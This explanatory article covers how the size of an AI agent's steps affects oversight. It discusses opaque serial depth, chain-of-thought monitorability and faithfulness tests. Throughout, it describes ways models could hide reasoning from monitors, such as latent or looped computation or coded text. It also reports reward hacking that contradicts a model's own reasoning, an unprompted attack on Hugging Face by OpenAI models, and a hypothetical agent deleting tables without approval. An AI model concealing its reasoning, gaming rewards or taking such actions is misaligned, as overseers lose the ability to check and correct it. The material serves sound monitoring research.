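# How the size of an AI model's steps affects auditing, control and capability

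## What a step is and what its size can limit

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a likely next token (a word or a fragment of one), appends it to the text and runs again on the result. The model produces all its output this way, from a one-line answer to a large piece of software. Developers train most current models to write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. They also put the model inside a scaffold, ordinary code that feeds the model information, splits up tasks and executes the commands the model writes. The model and scaffold together form an agent. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes agents that browse the internet, write and run code and collaborate with other agents, sometimes in sensitive settings such as critical national infrastructure.

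A step is one unit of a model's output, ending where something outside the model can read it or act on it. Step size, or granularity, is how much work, computation or time one step contains, and it can vary greatly. For example, if a company asks an agent to move its customer records from an old database to a new one, the agent could deliver the work in steps of at least six sizes.

| Step | In the migration | Who or what can respond when it ends |
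|---|---|---|
| A token | "cust", the start of a column name | The program that appends it and runs the model again |
| A sentence of reasoning | "Some phone numbers lack a country code, so I will use the billing country." | A monitor that reads the chain of thought |
| One command | A query that counts the rows in the old customer table | The scaffold, which can run the query or hold it for approval |
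| One subtask | The completed migration script | An engineer, or a set of automatic tests |
| The plan | Back up, write the script, rehearse on a copy, switch over, delete the old tables | An engineer who can strike out an item before work starts |
| The finished job | The new database in daily use | The staff and customers who rely on it |

These do not fit on a single scale. A model can write a plan in seconds that commits it to a day of work. The command that deletes the old customer table is shorter than the query that counts its rows, and without a backup nobody can undo it. So the length of a step in tokens or minutes is a poor guide to how much damage it can do. In *MONA*, a paper on training agents with deliberately short-sighted rewards, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) advise developers to keep each step safely smaller than one in which the agent could do something unacceptably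 dangerous. Their definition of a step is narrower than the one above, because a step ends only at a reward or at a response from the environment that the model could take into account. By that definition, a database query is a step because the database answers it, but a sentence of reasoning that gets no response is only part of a step.

The end of a step is an opportunity to inspect the work, but often nobody does. A checkpoint is a point where a person or program can inspect the work and stop, change or approve it. (Engineers also use the word for a saved copy of a model's weights.) The migration agent might run three hundred commands with a checkpoint at each, a single checkpoint before the switch-over, or none.

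### Three limits

Someone who asks for smaller steps may want to limit unread computation, unreviewed work, or the training span. These limits are easy to confuse, and a system can enforce one strictly without enforcing the others.

Unread computation is processing inside the model that doesn't pass through text a person could read. To produce each token, a standard model runs the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, and people cannot easily interpret the numbers that pass between them. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out that in this design, results from late layers can get back to early ones only through the written text. A long enough chain of dependent reasoning therefore has to pass through the text, and they call the length of the longest chain that can stay hidden the opaque serial depth.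 In the migration, a limit on unread computation would require the agent to write out how it intends to treat a missing country code before it produces the query that fills one in.

Models differ in how much they can do without writing. OpenAI built GPT-6 Astra with a technique that improves performance but also makes the model reveal less of its thinking, according to The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*. When AISI had Astra solve maths problems with no written working, it managed ones that would take a strong competition student roughly 40 minutes, the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). Earlier models had only managed problems that would take about 6 minutes. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, who answered concerns about the design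 by saying that the depth of computation in the company's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Astra could solve much longer problems without a large increase in depth, since a model may make better use of the same number of layers.

Unreviewed work is everything the model does between one checkpoint and the next, whether or not it is readable. It is most naturally measured in minutes or commands. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that, in the longest sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, the time the agent worked before stopping had risen in three months from under 25 minutes to over 45. This is only a rough measure of unreviewed work, because during that time the user may be away or may be watching the agent and able to interrupt it.

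Developers set the training span earlier, before anyone puts the agent to work. In reinforcement learning they let a model act, score what it did, and adjust it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The training span is the stretch of behaviour over which later results can reward earlier actions. Write $r_i$ for the reward at step $i$. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the model's choice at that step to raise the expected value of

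$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

and so on to the end of the job, where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the later rewards count. With a training span of one step, everything after $r_i$ drops out.

The difference matters when one step affects how a later step is scored. Suppose that in training the agent first writes the tests that will check the copied records, and then writes the script that has to pass them (the case adapts an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues). Weak tests make it easier for the script to score well, so if the span covers both steps, training reinforces the habit of writing weak tests, though no one intended that. If the span covers a single step, the reward for writing the tests depends only on the grader's opinion of them.

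Suppose the trained agent runs the migration overnight. It writes clear reasoning before every command, but nobody looks at any of it until morning. Unread computation stays low because the agent writes out its reasoning, yet the whole night's work goes unreviewed. At 2 a.m. the agent notes that all the records have arrived in the new database and deletes the old tables, which the billing department's software still uses. The log is very useful for working out what went wrong, but nobody read it in time to prevent the deletion.

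The opposite arrangement is just as easy to build: the agent thinks for an hour in a form nobody can read, proposes one command and waits for an engineer to approve or refuse it. Holden Karnofsky's version of process-based supervision permits this, provided that the agent cannot interact with the outside world while it thinks. The engineer has a chance to prevent the harm to the billing department, because every deletion needs approval before it takes effect, but has no account of why the agent chose the command.

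Training could have given either agent a long span or a short one, and adding checkpoints to a deployed agent does not change what its training rewarded. A short span also does not limit a model to short jobs. Farquhar and colleagues note that models trained only to predict the next token still write coherent paragraphs.

Monitoring practice already treats reasoning and actions as separate things to inspect. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors, now commonly language models, that review an agent's tool calls and outputs, its chain of thought, or both. But the limits affect one another. If developers count the training span in steps, making each step smaller also shortens the span unless they increase the number of steps.

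### The case for small steps

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022) asks for something like all three limits at once, without separating them. The essay explains the thinking behind Elicit, an AI research assistant developed by their research group, Ought. It places machine learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, developers optimize the system end to end and supervise final results. At the other, they build on "human-understandable task decompositions, with direct supervision of reasoning steps". In training, outcome supervision means training or selecting a model by judging only its final result, and process supervision means doing so by judging its intermediate steps. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) applies these terms to maths, where an outcome grader looks at the final answer and a process grader marks each step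 of the solution.

The argument starts from how people come to trust complicated work. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it, even though they had no earlier Webb telescopes to judge by. Stuhlmüller and Byun also give the example of a person who wants to know whether iron supplements will help or hurt. That person can specify the kind of iron and the benefit, search for papers, check whether each one is a randomised trial on similar people with an acceptable risk of bias, discard those that aren't, and summarise the rest. Someone else can check any part of this work without waiting to see what the supplements do.

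They see two advantages in this. The first is that it can be used where outcome data comes too late or not at all, as in forecasting over decades or setting policy, which are among the tasks people most need help with. If a developer can break such a task into short subtasks that make sense on their own, an approach known as factored cognition, people can demonstrate and grade the subtasks instead. The second advantage is that a system nobody trains on outcomes has no outcome measure to game. They expect that a capable enough system trained on such a measure, which is always a stand-in for what people actually want, will eventually corrupt it wherever that is easier than doing the work. They also want to limit the black-box computation inside each component, so that people have a better chance of knowing what the component does.

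One of their examples shows why the training span needs separate treatment. Suppose a question-answering system uses separate networks to turn a question into web searches, pull relevant extracts from the results, and condense those into an answer. If developers train each network on human demonstrations or feedback for its own task, the system is process-based. If they instead train the network that writes the searches on how highly people rate the final answers, as in OpenAI's browsing model WebGPT, the system becomes more outcome-based even though its steps stay the same size.

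With a longer training span, the pieces may stop meaning what their labels suggest. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, has a component that looks like a model of the world. Because training tuned all the components jointly for reward, that component need not represent the world in a way a person could interpret. If the same thing happens to a language model's written steps, a reviewer has less reason to believe them when the training span is long, even if the steps are small and give the reviewer plenty to read.

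Whether supervision covers process or outcome depends on the size of the step. An engineer who grades the migration script is supervising the process of the whole job, but also the outcome of however the agent wrote the script. Within the smallest step that anyone grades, only the outcome is supervised. Stuhlmüller and Byun acknowledge that neural networks are always outcome-based to some extent, because training adjusts each layer to improve the whole network's performance.

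However, small steps take more effort and can discard context. An engineer who approves three hundred commands loses much of the time the agent was supposed to save, and may not be able to judge them anyway. For example, a command that sets the country to Ireland wherever the field is blank looks reckless in isolation, but it is correct if the agent found earlier that every blank record came from the Dublin branch. The agent can lack this context too, if its scaffold starts each subtask without passing on that finding. The performance, money or time people give up to make a system easier to oversee is its capability cost, often called an alignment tax. Stuhlmüller and Byun themselves acknowledge that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any single metric. But the capability cost can be negative. In OpenAI's maths experiments, process supervision picked out more correct answers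 than outcome supervision did, though OpenAI did not know how far the result would apply beyond maths. Where checking is the constraint, Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to shrink the step to the largest unit they can evaluate accurately. For most of the migration, that might be the whole script, run against a copy of the data, but for deleting the old tables it is a single command.

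## How much reasoning fits inside one unread step

A language model does work that nobody reads to produce even a single token. In this work, called a forward pass, the model turns each token of the text so far into a list of numbers and runs these lists through its layers in order. In a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, every layer can combine information from all the earlier tokens at once. A longer text gives the model more tokens to process in parallel but adds hardly any steps that must happen one after another. A model with 60 layers applies the same 60 layers to a ten-word question and to a ten-thousand-word one.

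Some jobs can be done in parallel. To count the customer records with no country, a program can check them all at the same time and add up the results. Other jobs have to go in order. Suppose the old database shows that customer 18 merged into customer 402, who later merged into customer 77, and so on. To find the final account, the program has to finish each lookup before starting the next. It can take shortcuts, such as working out where two merges lead from every record, then four, then eight. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the chain, while the number of layers is fixed.

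The model can avoid this limit by writing out an intermediate result. Once it has written "402", that token is part of the input to the next pass, where the model has all its layers available again to work with it.

### What written tokens add

Complexity theorists describe such a computation as a circuit, a network of simple operations called gates. The circuit's depth is the number of gates along its longest path. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, start from earlier proofs that a transformer which answers immediately can solve only problems that are solvable by circuits whose depth stays constant as the input grows. If widely believed conjectures in complexity theory hold, such a model cannot solve every instance of some simple-looking problems, however well developers train it. These include deciding whether one point in a network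 of one-way links leads to another, and tracking the state of an arbitrary finite-state machine, a device like a turnstile that moves between a few states as inputs arrive.

How much the written tokens help depends on how their number grows with input length. If it grows logarithmically, the model gains very little, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete reasoning problem that this would help solve. If it grows in proportion to the input, the model can simulate any finite-state machine. If it grows as the square of the input length, the model can answer the question about one-way links. A model that may write any polynomial number of tokens can solve exactly the problems that a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time. These constructions use a slightly modified transformer and show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

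*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer that writes $T$ tokens can do whatever a circuit of $T$ gates can. The transformer in the proof imitates the circuit one gate at a time. It looks up the gate's two inputs in the text so far, computes the output and writes it down. Writing a result resets its depth to zero, because every layer can then use it.

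Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to work out the combined effect of a sequence of shuffles of five objects. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly around 20%, which is what guessing among five options would give. Models with written steps have the intermediate results in their training examples, and this extra information could explain why they do better. To test this, Li and colleagues trained other models to predict the same intermediate results without reading them back. The models that wrote the results down and read them still did better, especially when they had few layers.

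These theorems concern what some transformer could do. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove a limit that holds for every transformer, however it was trained. A model whose chain of thought is replaced with filler or a restatement of the question can do no better than the best constant-depth circuit for that task. When they erased the chains of open models on two sets of competition maths problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. The drop shows how much these models relied on their chains, but it doesn't test the theorem exactly, because nobody knows what a constant-depth circuit could score on those problems. Shuffling the sentences didn't reduce accuracy, probably because the models could still find the answer among them, but shuffling the individual tokens reduced it as much as erasing everything.

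He and colleagues add that none of this requires the chain to be readable by a person. The theorem would still hold if the tokens were in a private code. It describes what happens as inputs grow without limit, and it gives no figure for how much a particular model can do before it has to write.

### Measuring the hidden part

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed opaque serial depth to supply such a figure. Counting layers would be simpler, but engineers would have to agree on what a layer is, and whether a small normalisation step counts as much as a large attention step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count gates instead. For a network that computes the function $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights, they define

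$$\text{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \text{Length}(P)$$

Here $C$ ranges over the circuits that compute the same function, and $P$ over the paths through each circuit. The definition takes the longest path through the shallowest circuit. It also limits the circuit's size to a polynomial in the number of weights, since otherwise an enormous lookup table could compute almost anything at low depth.

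A model's opaque serial depth is the depth of the longest stretch of computation between points that a person could interpret. If a model reasons in text and every token counts as interpretable, this is the depth of one forward pass, however much the model writes.

One of their examples, small enough to work by hand, is a network that takes one number, passes it through two hidden layers of four units each, and outputs one number. Each gate can combine at most two values, and gates that don't depend on each other run in parallel.

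- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple nonlinear function, for a depth of 2.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four values by weights (1), adds the products in pairs (2) and applies the function (1), for a depth of 4.
- The output unit multiplies four values by weights (1) and adds the products in pairs (2), for a depth of 3.

The total is 9. Doubling the width of both hidden layers would raise it only to 11, because adding eight numbers in pairs takes one more round than adding four.

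Finding the shallowest circuit for a real model is infeasible, but any correct circuit gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. For Google's open Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds of 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter version and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 to the larger model's bound. Many of the operations counted are additions within very large sums, so 11,662 is far from a count of thoughts.

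The depth changes much more when something other than written tokens can carry results forward. A recurrent network passes a list of numbers from each token to the next. With a latent chain of thought, as in Meta's Coconut, the model ends each reasoning step by feeding the numbers from its last layer back into its first instead of choosing a word. In the table, $L$ is the number of layers, $T$ the number of tokens, $D$ the width (how many numbers the model keeps for each token) and $T_{cot}$ the number of reasoning steps. The growth rates leave out constant factors.

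| Design | Where results can travel unread | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer reasoning in text | Up through the layers, once per token | $L(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Recurrent network | Up through the layers and along the text | $(L + T)\log D$ |
| Transformer with latent chain of thought | From the last layer back to the first at every reasoning step | $L\,T_{cot}(\log T + \log D)$ |
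| Model with unreadable long-term memory | Into a store that later runs read and rewrite | No bound in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ |

### Deciding which text counts

All these figures depend on which points count as interpretable. To decide this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether people or other models can answer questions about the reasoning from the content of a point alone, or asking whether training encouraged the model to keep ordinary human meanings there.

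Sheffield and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, turn the question about training into a stricter rule. Their measure, NLS depth, treats a point as breaking up a hidden path only if the model learned in pre-training to produce human-understandable material there, such as prose, code or images. The rule excludes points where developers have added new symbols or continuous values to what the model can output, or have modified the model to treat its tokens as some other kind of data. A model that reasons in tokens invented for the purpose therefore keeps accumulating depth, even though it writes one discrete token at a time.

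A chain of thought that becomes garbled during ordinary reinforcement learning still counts as readable under this measure. Sheffield and colleagues defined it this way so that a developer can calculate the depth from the design and training plan before training the model, whereas a test of legibility requires the finished model. But the measure can't detect legibility lost during training.

They also count gates differently, treating any function of two 32-bit values as a single operation. This gives Gemma 3 1B a depth of at most 1,954, less than half of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' figure for the same model. Depths can therefore be compared only if they use the same definition. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies that keep their designs secret report depth as a multiple of a public model's.

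For a standard transformer they give the approximation

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17\big)$$

where $d$ is the width, $S$ is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. For Gemma 3 1B, with 26 layers, a width of 1,152 and room for 32,768 tokens, this gives 1,976, very close to their detailed count. A much larger model might have 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and room for 131,072 tokens. Its depth would be about $100 \times (52 + 17 + 17) = 8{,}600$, and twice as much text would add only 100. If the same model took 1,000 latent reasoning steps between readable outputs, its depth would be 8.6 million.

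Ordinary scaling increases depth slowly. Among open models that reason in text, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000. In the open models they examined, depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses per token. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, they project that depth will grow by a factor of about 1.22 a year, doubling every three to four years. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would take around 35 years, while a switch to latent reasoning could produce that increase in a single generation of models.

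Two recent open models are unusually deep for their number of layers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeats a small normalisation procedure twice in every layer, which adds about 12,200 operations over its 61 layers. Each repetition handles only 16 numbers and uses nothing the model has learned, so it can't hide any reasoning, and Sheffield and colleagues regard the high figure as a flaw in their definition. They are more worried about Kimi-K3, which uses a form of attention that carries a running state along the text. This extra depth is part of the model's learned computation, though they think it probably matters less than the same depth from stacked layers.

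### When the hidden part is partly readable

In DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model from Google DeepMind, the amount of reasoning that fits inside one unread step can vary greatly depending on which points count as readable. The model fills a block of text with random tokens and revises them all together over as many as 48 passes, instead of writing from left to right. Between passes it carries forward the draft tokens and, for each position, a list of numbers that blends the currently likely tokens.

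*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) calculates that DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth is at most 608,016 if the blends count as unreadable. That is 28.6 times the figure for the Gemma 4 model it is based on. If the blends count as readable, the bound is 1.1 times the Gemma 4 figure. The higher bound assumes all 48 passes, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would cut the bound to about a third.

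They then tested whether the blends were readable. When they removed each blend's information about tokens with a probability below 3%, the model did as well as before on coding, maths and science benchmarks. In its responses to 800 user prompts, even in the first few passes, over 85% of the tokens above that threshold matched or resembled a word that ended up in the same position or nearby. Most of what the model carried forward was therefore guesses about its own final text. When Engels and colleagues ran the monitoring tests that OpenAI researchers had developed for ordinary models, DiffusionGemma did about as well as Gemma 4. This may be partly because long answers span several blocks, which the model writes in order.

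However, the finished text can leave out a step that the answer depended on. Engels and colleagues asked the model to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and to replace any final digit 3 with "Gold". The model sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out the next terms, and only then replaced it with "Gold". A reviewer could see this in the drafts but not in the final answer.

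Sheffield and colleagues still classify DiffusionGemma as having high depth, because pre-training never gave the blended numbers a clear human meaning. They doubt that methods for interpreting such numbers can fully replace a written chain of thought, and expect them to work less well on larger models. Engels and colleagues are also cautious about extending their result to other models, because DiffusionGemma's design pulls the blended numbers towards the representations of real words. Heavy training on outcomes could make a future model's blended numbers far more opaque.

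### The dispute over Astra

Opaque depth became a public controversy in September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used recurrent depth. A model with this design, also called a looped transformer, sends its numbers through some of the same layers more than once before it writes each token. Sebastian Raschka, who wrote a book on building reasoning models, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model that runs through its 22 layers twice. It computes like a 44-layer model but stores the weights for only 22 layers. A looped model can still write out a chain of thought, but the unread computation before each token grows roughly in proportion to the number of loops.

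In Kahn's *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (2026), a Fortune article, the policy researcher Peter Wildeford explained that reading chains of thought was one of the few ways to piece together what happened in July, when several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

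Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, but said the reasons did not depend on changes in architecture.

If Pachocki is right, Astra's jump is far smaller than the thousandfold one that long latent reasoning would bring. Its exact size is uncertain, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4's depth, and GPT-4 is an old point of comparison. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models just before Astra were plausibly about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. If so, Astra could be two or three times deeper than its immediate predecessors. Even a doubling would match several years of ordinary scaling.

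It is also unclear whether OpenAI used looping and, if so, how. According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers said they had limited looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Raschka thought looping highly likely but unconfirmed, and noted that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers. Pachocki also did not explain how he had counted. In one variant of the looped design, different passes share stored results from earlier tokens, so the hidden path can lengthen with every token the model writes.

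Outsiders can't check any of this without details that companies guard closely. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), Anthropic has said it would "generally seek" to tell external evaluators about a model's architecture if this were highly relevant to a risk assessment, but it also warned of a high risk of leaks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reported that OpenAI's own tests found a substantial drop in how well monitors could use Astra's chain of thought, though nobody outside the company has established the cause.

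### A large model that writes little or a small one that writes more

A model may also write less because it is more capable. Raschka points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance. He thinks better models normally write shorter reasoning because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, and he doubts that looping is a significant cause. Whatever the cause, shorter reasoning gives readers less evidence of how the model reached its answer.

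*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025), the source of the tests used on DiffusionGemma, found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor. A developer who needs a certain level of performance may therefore be able to choose between a larger model that reasons briefly and a smaller one that reasons at length, and the smaller one is likely to be easier to monitor.

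The Gemma 3 bounds give a rough idea of the tradeoff. Over 1,000 tokens, the 27-billion-parameter model could carry out at most about 11.7 million operations in sequence. The 1-billion-parameter model would need about 2,600 tokens to match that, so a reader would have 1,600 more tokens to inspect, and the longest hidden stretch of computation would be less than half as long. The smaller model still wouldn't be as capable, because the larger one knows far more and extra tokens can't supply facts the smaller one never learned. Those tokens also take time and money to produce, which makes this a capability cost in the sense used earlier.

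### What a bound on depth leaves open

A low bound rules out long hidden chains of reasoning, but it doesn't show how much a model can do with the depth it has. Astra's gains without written working extend beyond AISI's maths problems. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of 37 benchmarks taken without a chain of thought, while GPT-5.5 had reached that level on 4. Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 would not have led anyone to expect this. Evaluators have to test a model to find out how much it can do unread, and even then it may not use all of that ability without its usual reasoning.

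Much harmful behaviour may need very little depth. In the migration, an agent that fills in a missing country from the billing address makes one short inference. It can easily do this within a forward pass, so it doesn't have to mention the inference. Sheffield and colleagues accept that models can do some bad things without much hidden reasoning, but they hope that the most dangerous projects, such as setting up an unauthorised copy of the model inside the company that built it, require a plan developed and revised over many steps. If so, a shallow model would have to do some of that planning in its chain of thought.

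Even then, the bound guarantees only that the planning passes through tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer could in principle learn to hide a code in ordinary-looking text. This would not change its opaque serial depth. Researchers have to establish by experiment how far the words reflect what produced the answer.

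## Whether a written step shows what produced it

Suppose the migration agent writes that it will take missing country codes from the billing address because that field is the most reliable. The sentence is easy to read, but it may not show why the agent chose that field. The agent may have followed a comment in the old code that recommended the billing address and not mentioned the comment. It may have chosen the billing address before it wrote anything and supplied the reason afterwards. Or training may have gradually changed how the agent uses the word "reliable", so that it no longer means what English readers think it means.

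A reviewer who relies on written steps needs them to be legible, meaning a person can read them; faithful, meaning they reflect what produced the answer or action; and sufficient, meaning they contain what the reviewer needs to make the decision. A step can have any one of these properties without the others.

Legibility is the easiest to check, and it is already declining in some models. Bronson Schoen, a researcher at the safety organisation Apollo Research, reads the chains of thought of frontier models, partly through a collaboration with OpenAI. According to 凤凰网科技, he found that over training, words such as "vantage", "illusions" and "disclaim" came to appear much more often than they do in ordinary English. He estimated that they kept roughly their English meaning a third of the time. Otherwise, he couldn't tell what they meant. "Craft" had come to mean assembling the text that users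 would see.

Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, describe two ways an explanation can be unfaithful. It is incomplete if it leaves out something that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites something that didn't. They give an example from earlier work in which GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It preferred the woman, and switched to the other candidate when the experimenters swapped their genders. Across 100 trials, its explanations often cited skills and age, but never gender.

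A model's answer can also contradict its reasoning. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes models trained with a reward for choosing option A. Some worked out the right number in their reasoning and then chose A anyway, in one case after arguing explicitly against A.

Even a faithful step may not give an engineer enough information. The migration agent's 2 a.m. note may have given its real reason for deleting the old tables, but an engineer who read it would not have learned that the billing department still used them. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that reasoning can also give a monitor useful evidence without faithfully explaining the answer. If the agent had written that another program was connected to the old tables, and then ignored this, the remark would not explain the deletion, but it would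 give an engineer enough reason to stop the deletion.

### Testing whether the text matters

Reading a model's written steps isn't enough to establish whether they produced its answer. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) observes that a consistent chain looks the same whether the model reasoned step by step or explained its answer afterwards. Experimenters therefore have to change the text and see what the model does.

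Take the chain of merged accounts again, in which customer 402 merged into customer 77. Asked for customer 18's final account, the agent writes "402" and then answers "77". An experimenter replaces "402" with "511", a customer who merged into customer 90, and has the model answer again. If it answers 90, it is working from the written step. If it still answers 77, it got there from the question and ignored its own text. Write $e_1$ for the question, $e_2$ for the written step, $f_2$ for the correct rule from step to answer, and $f$ for the correct rule from question straight to answer. The model's answer $\hat{f}_2(e_1, e_2)$ then satisfies one of two conditions:

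$$\hat{f}_2(e_1, e_2) = f_2(e_2) \ \text{(stepwise)} \qquad\qquad \hat{f}_2(e_1, e_2) = f(e_1) \ \text{(skip-step)}$$

Each has to hold for every pair, including pairs that don't belong together.

In real models, some written steps affect the answer and others barely do. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, slightly altered the numbers in a step, made the model answer immediately, and measured how much its confidence in its original answer changed. They tested each step both with the earlier steps intact and with the earlier numbers altered too, because a step can look unnecessary when other steps back it up. On competition maths problems, the two changes in confidence averaged half a percentage point or less for about 35% of the steps in the open model Kimi-K2.6, and for nearly 60% in the smaller Qwen3.6-35B. Another model kept most of its accuracy when the researchers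 deleted the half of its steps that affected its confidence least.

Experimenters can also cut a model's reasoning short to see when it had its answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) stopped DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B partway through their reasoning and forced them to answer. They also trained probes, small classifiers that predict the final answer from the numbers inside the model. On easy questions that mostly test recall, the probes could predict the answer long before a monitor could tell it from the text. Using the probes to decide when to stop cut token use by up to 80% on these questions, with similar accuracy. On hard science questions it cut token use by up to 30%, which suggests that the models needed much more of that text to reach their answers.

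Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, found a similar pattern in nine open models. They compared when a model seemed to settle on its answer internally with when the answer appeared in the text. In 58% of the mismatches they detected, the internal answer had already stabilised while the model went on writing as if it were still deliberating. Replacing this text barely changed final accuracy.

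Some apparent changes of mind are real. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and "aha" moments occurred almost entirely in responses where the probes also showed a large shift. Zhao and colleagues found self-checks that the model ignored. The two findings are compatible because a response can contain one check that changes the answer and several that don't.

Altering the text can't reveal a cause that the text never mentions, so researchers plant one in the prompt. Luo and colleagues gave two open models 2,000 multiple-choice questions, with and without a remark favoring a randomly chosen option, such as "I like 'implausible' out of all the options". When the remark switched a model's answer to that option, another model judged whether the explanation gave the remark as a reason. After a correction for answers that would have switched by chance, Qwen3.5-9B disclosed the remark 22.5%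 of the time and Gemma-4-12B 12%. When Luo and colleagues told the models to ignore the user's opinion, the rates fell to about 2% and zero.

Models trained to reason at length may disclose more. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a test in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts, though the test used only one kind of hint.

A result for one model may not carry over to another, even with the same format. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026), models followed a five-step format to answer questions on which a retrieved document conflicted with what they already knew. A planted mistake cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 78.1% to 28.0%. For three Claude models the effect was between −3% and +7%, although the format had improved their accuracy too. The steps were equally easy to read for all four models, but only Gemini clearly depended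 on them.

### Hiding the rest of the question

A model can draw on anything in front of it without saying so. One remedy is to put less in front of it. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested this on a model from the Claude 1.3 era, using 1,200 multiple-choice questions. One of them asked whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore. The model answered in three conditions:

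- In an ordinary chain of thought, it reasoned step by step in free text and then answered.
- With decomposition in one context, it wrote subquestions, such as when The Shins formed, and answered each in turn. The original question and everything written so far stayed in view.
- With factored decomposition, it wrote the subquestions, but the scaffold sent each one to the model in a fresh context that contained nothing else from the problem. The model then got the collected answers and the original question, and chose an option.

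| Measure | Ordinary chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (higher means more reliance on it) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

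The model scored 79.7% when it was given worked examples but wrote no reasoning. An ordinary chain of thought added 6.3 points, and factored decomposition kept only about a third of that gain. Some of the loss came from subquestions that made no sense out of context, which the model sometimes repeated without fixing.

The middle condition, in which the model wrote subquestions and answered them in one context, helps separate the effect of small steps from the effect of hidden context. The model was three times as likely to change its answer after a planted mistake as with an ordinary chain of thought, so it was relying more on its text. But it was also more easily swayed by the user's wrong suggestion than with an ordinary chain of thought. The suggestion was in its context when it wrote every subanswer, and it never mentioned it.

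A model that is asked in a separate context when Paramore formed isn't shown which option the user favours. The user's opinion can affect the date only if it gets into the subquestion, where a reviewer could read it. The scaffold removes everything except the step's stated input, so the model has nothing else to work from apart from what it learned in training.

This protection doesn't cover the beginning or end of the process. The model sees the full question when it writes the subquestions and when it combines the answers, so it can ask leading questions or disregard inconvenient answers. That may explain the 9.2 points it still lost. In another test, the correct option in every worked example was A, to bias the model towards A. This had little effect in any of the three conditions, so the test showed no clear advantage for separate contexts.

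A high score on the planted-mistake test also has a drawback, because a model that relies on its written steps will follow the wrong ones too.

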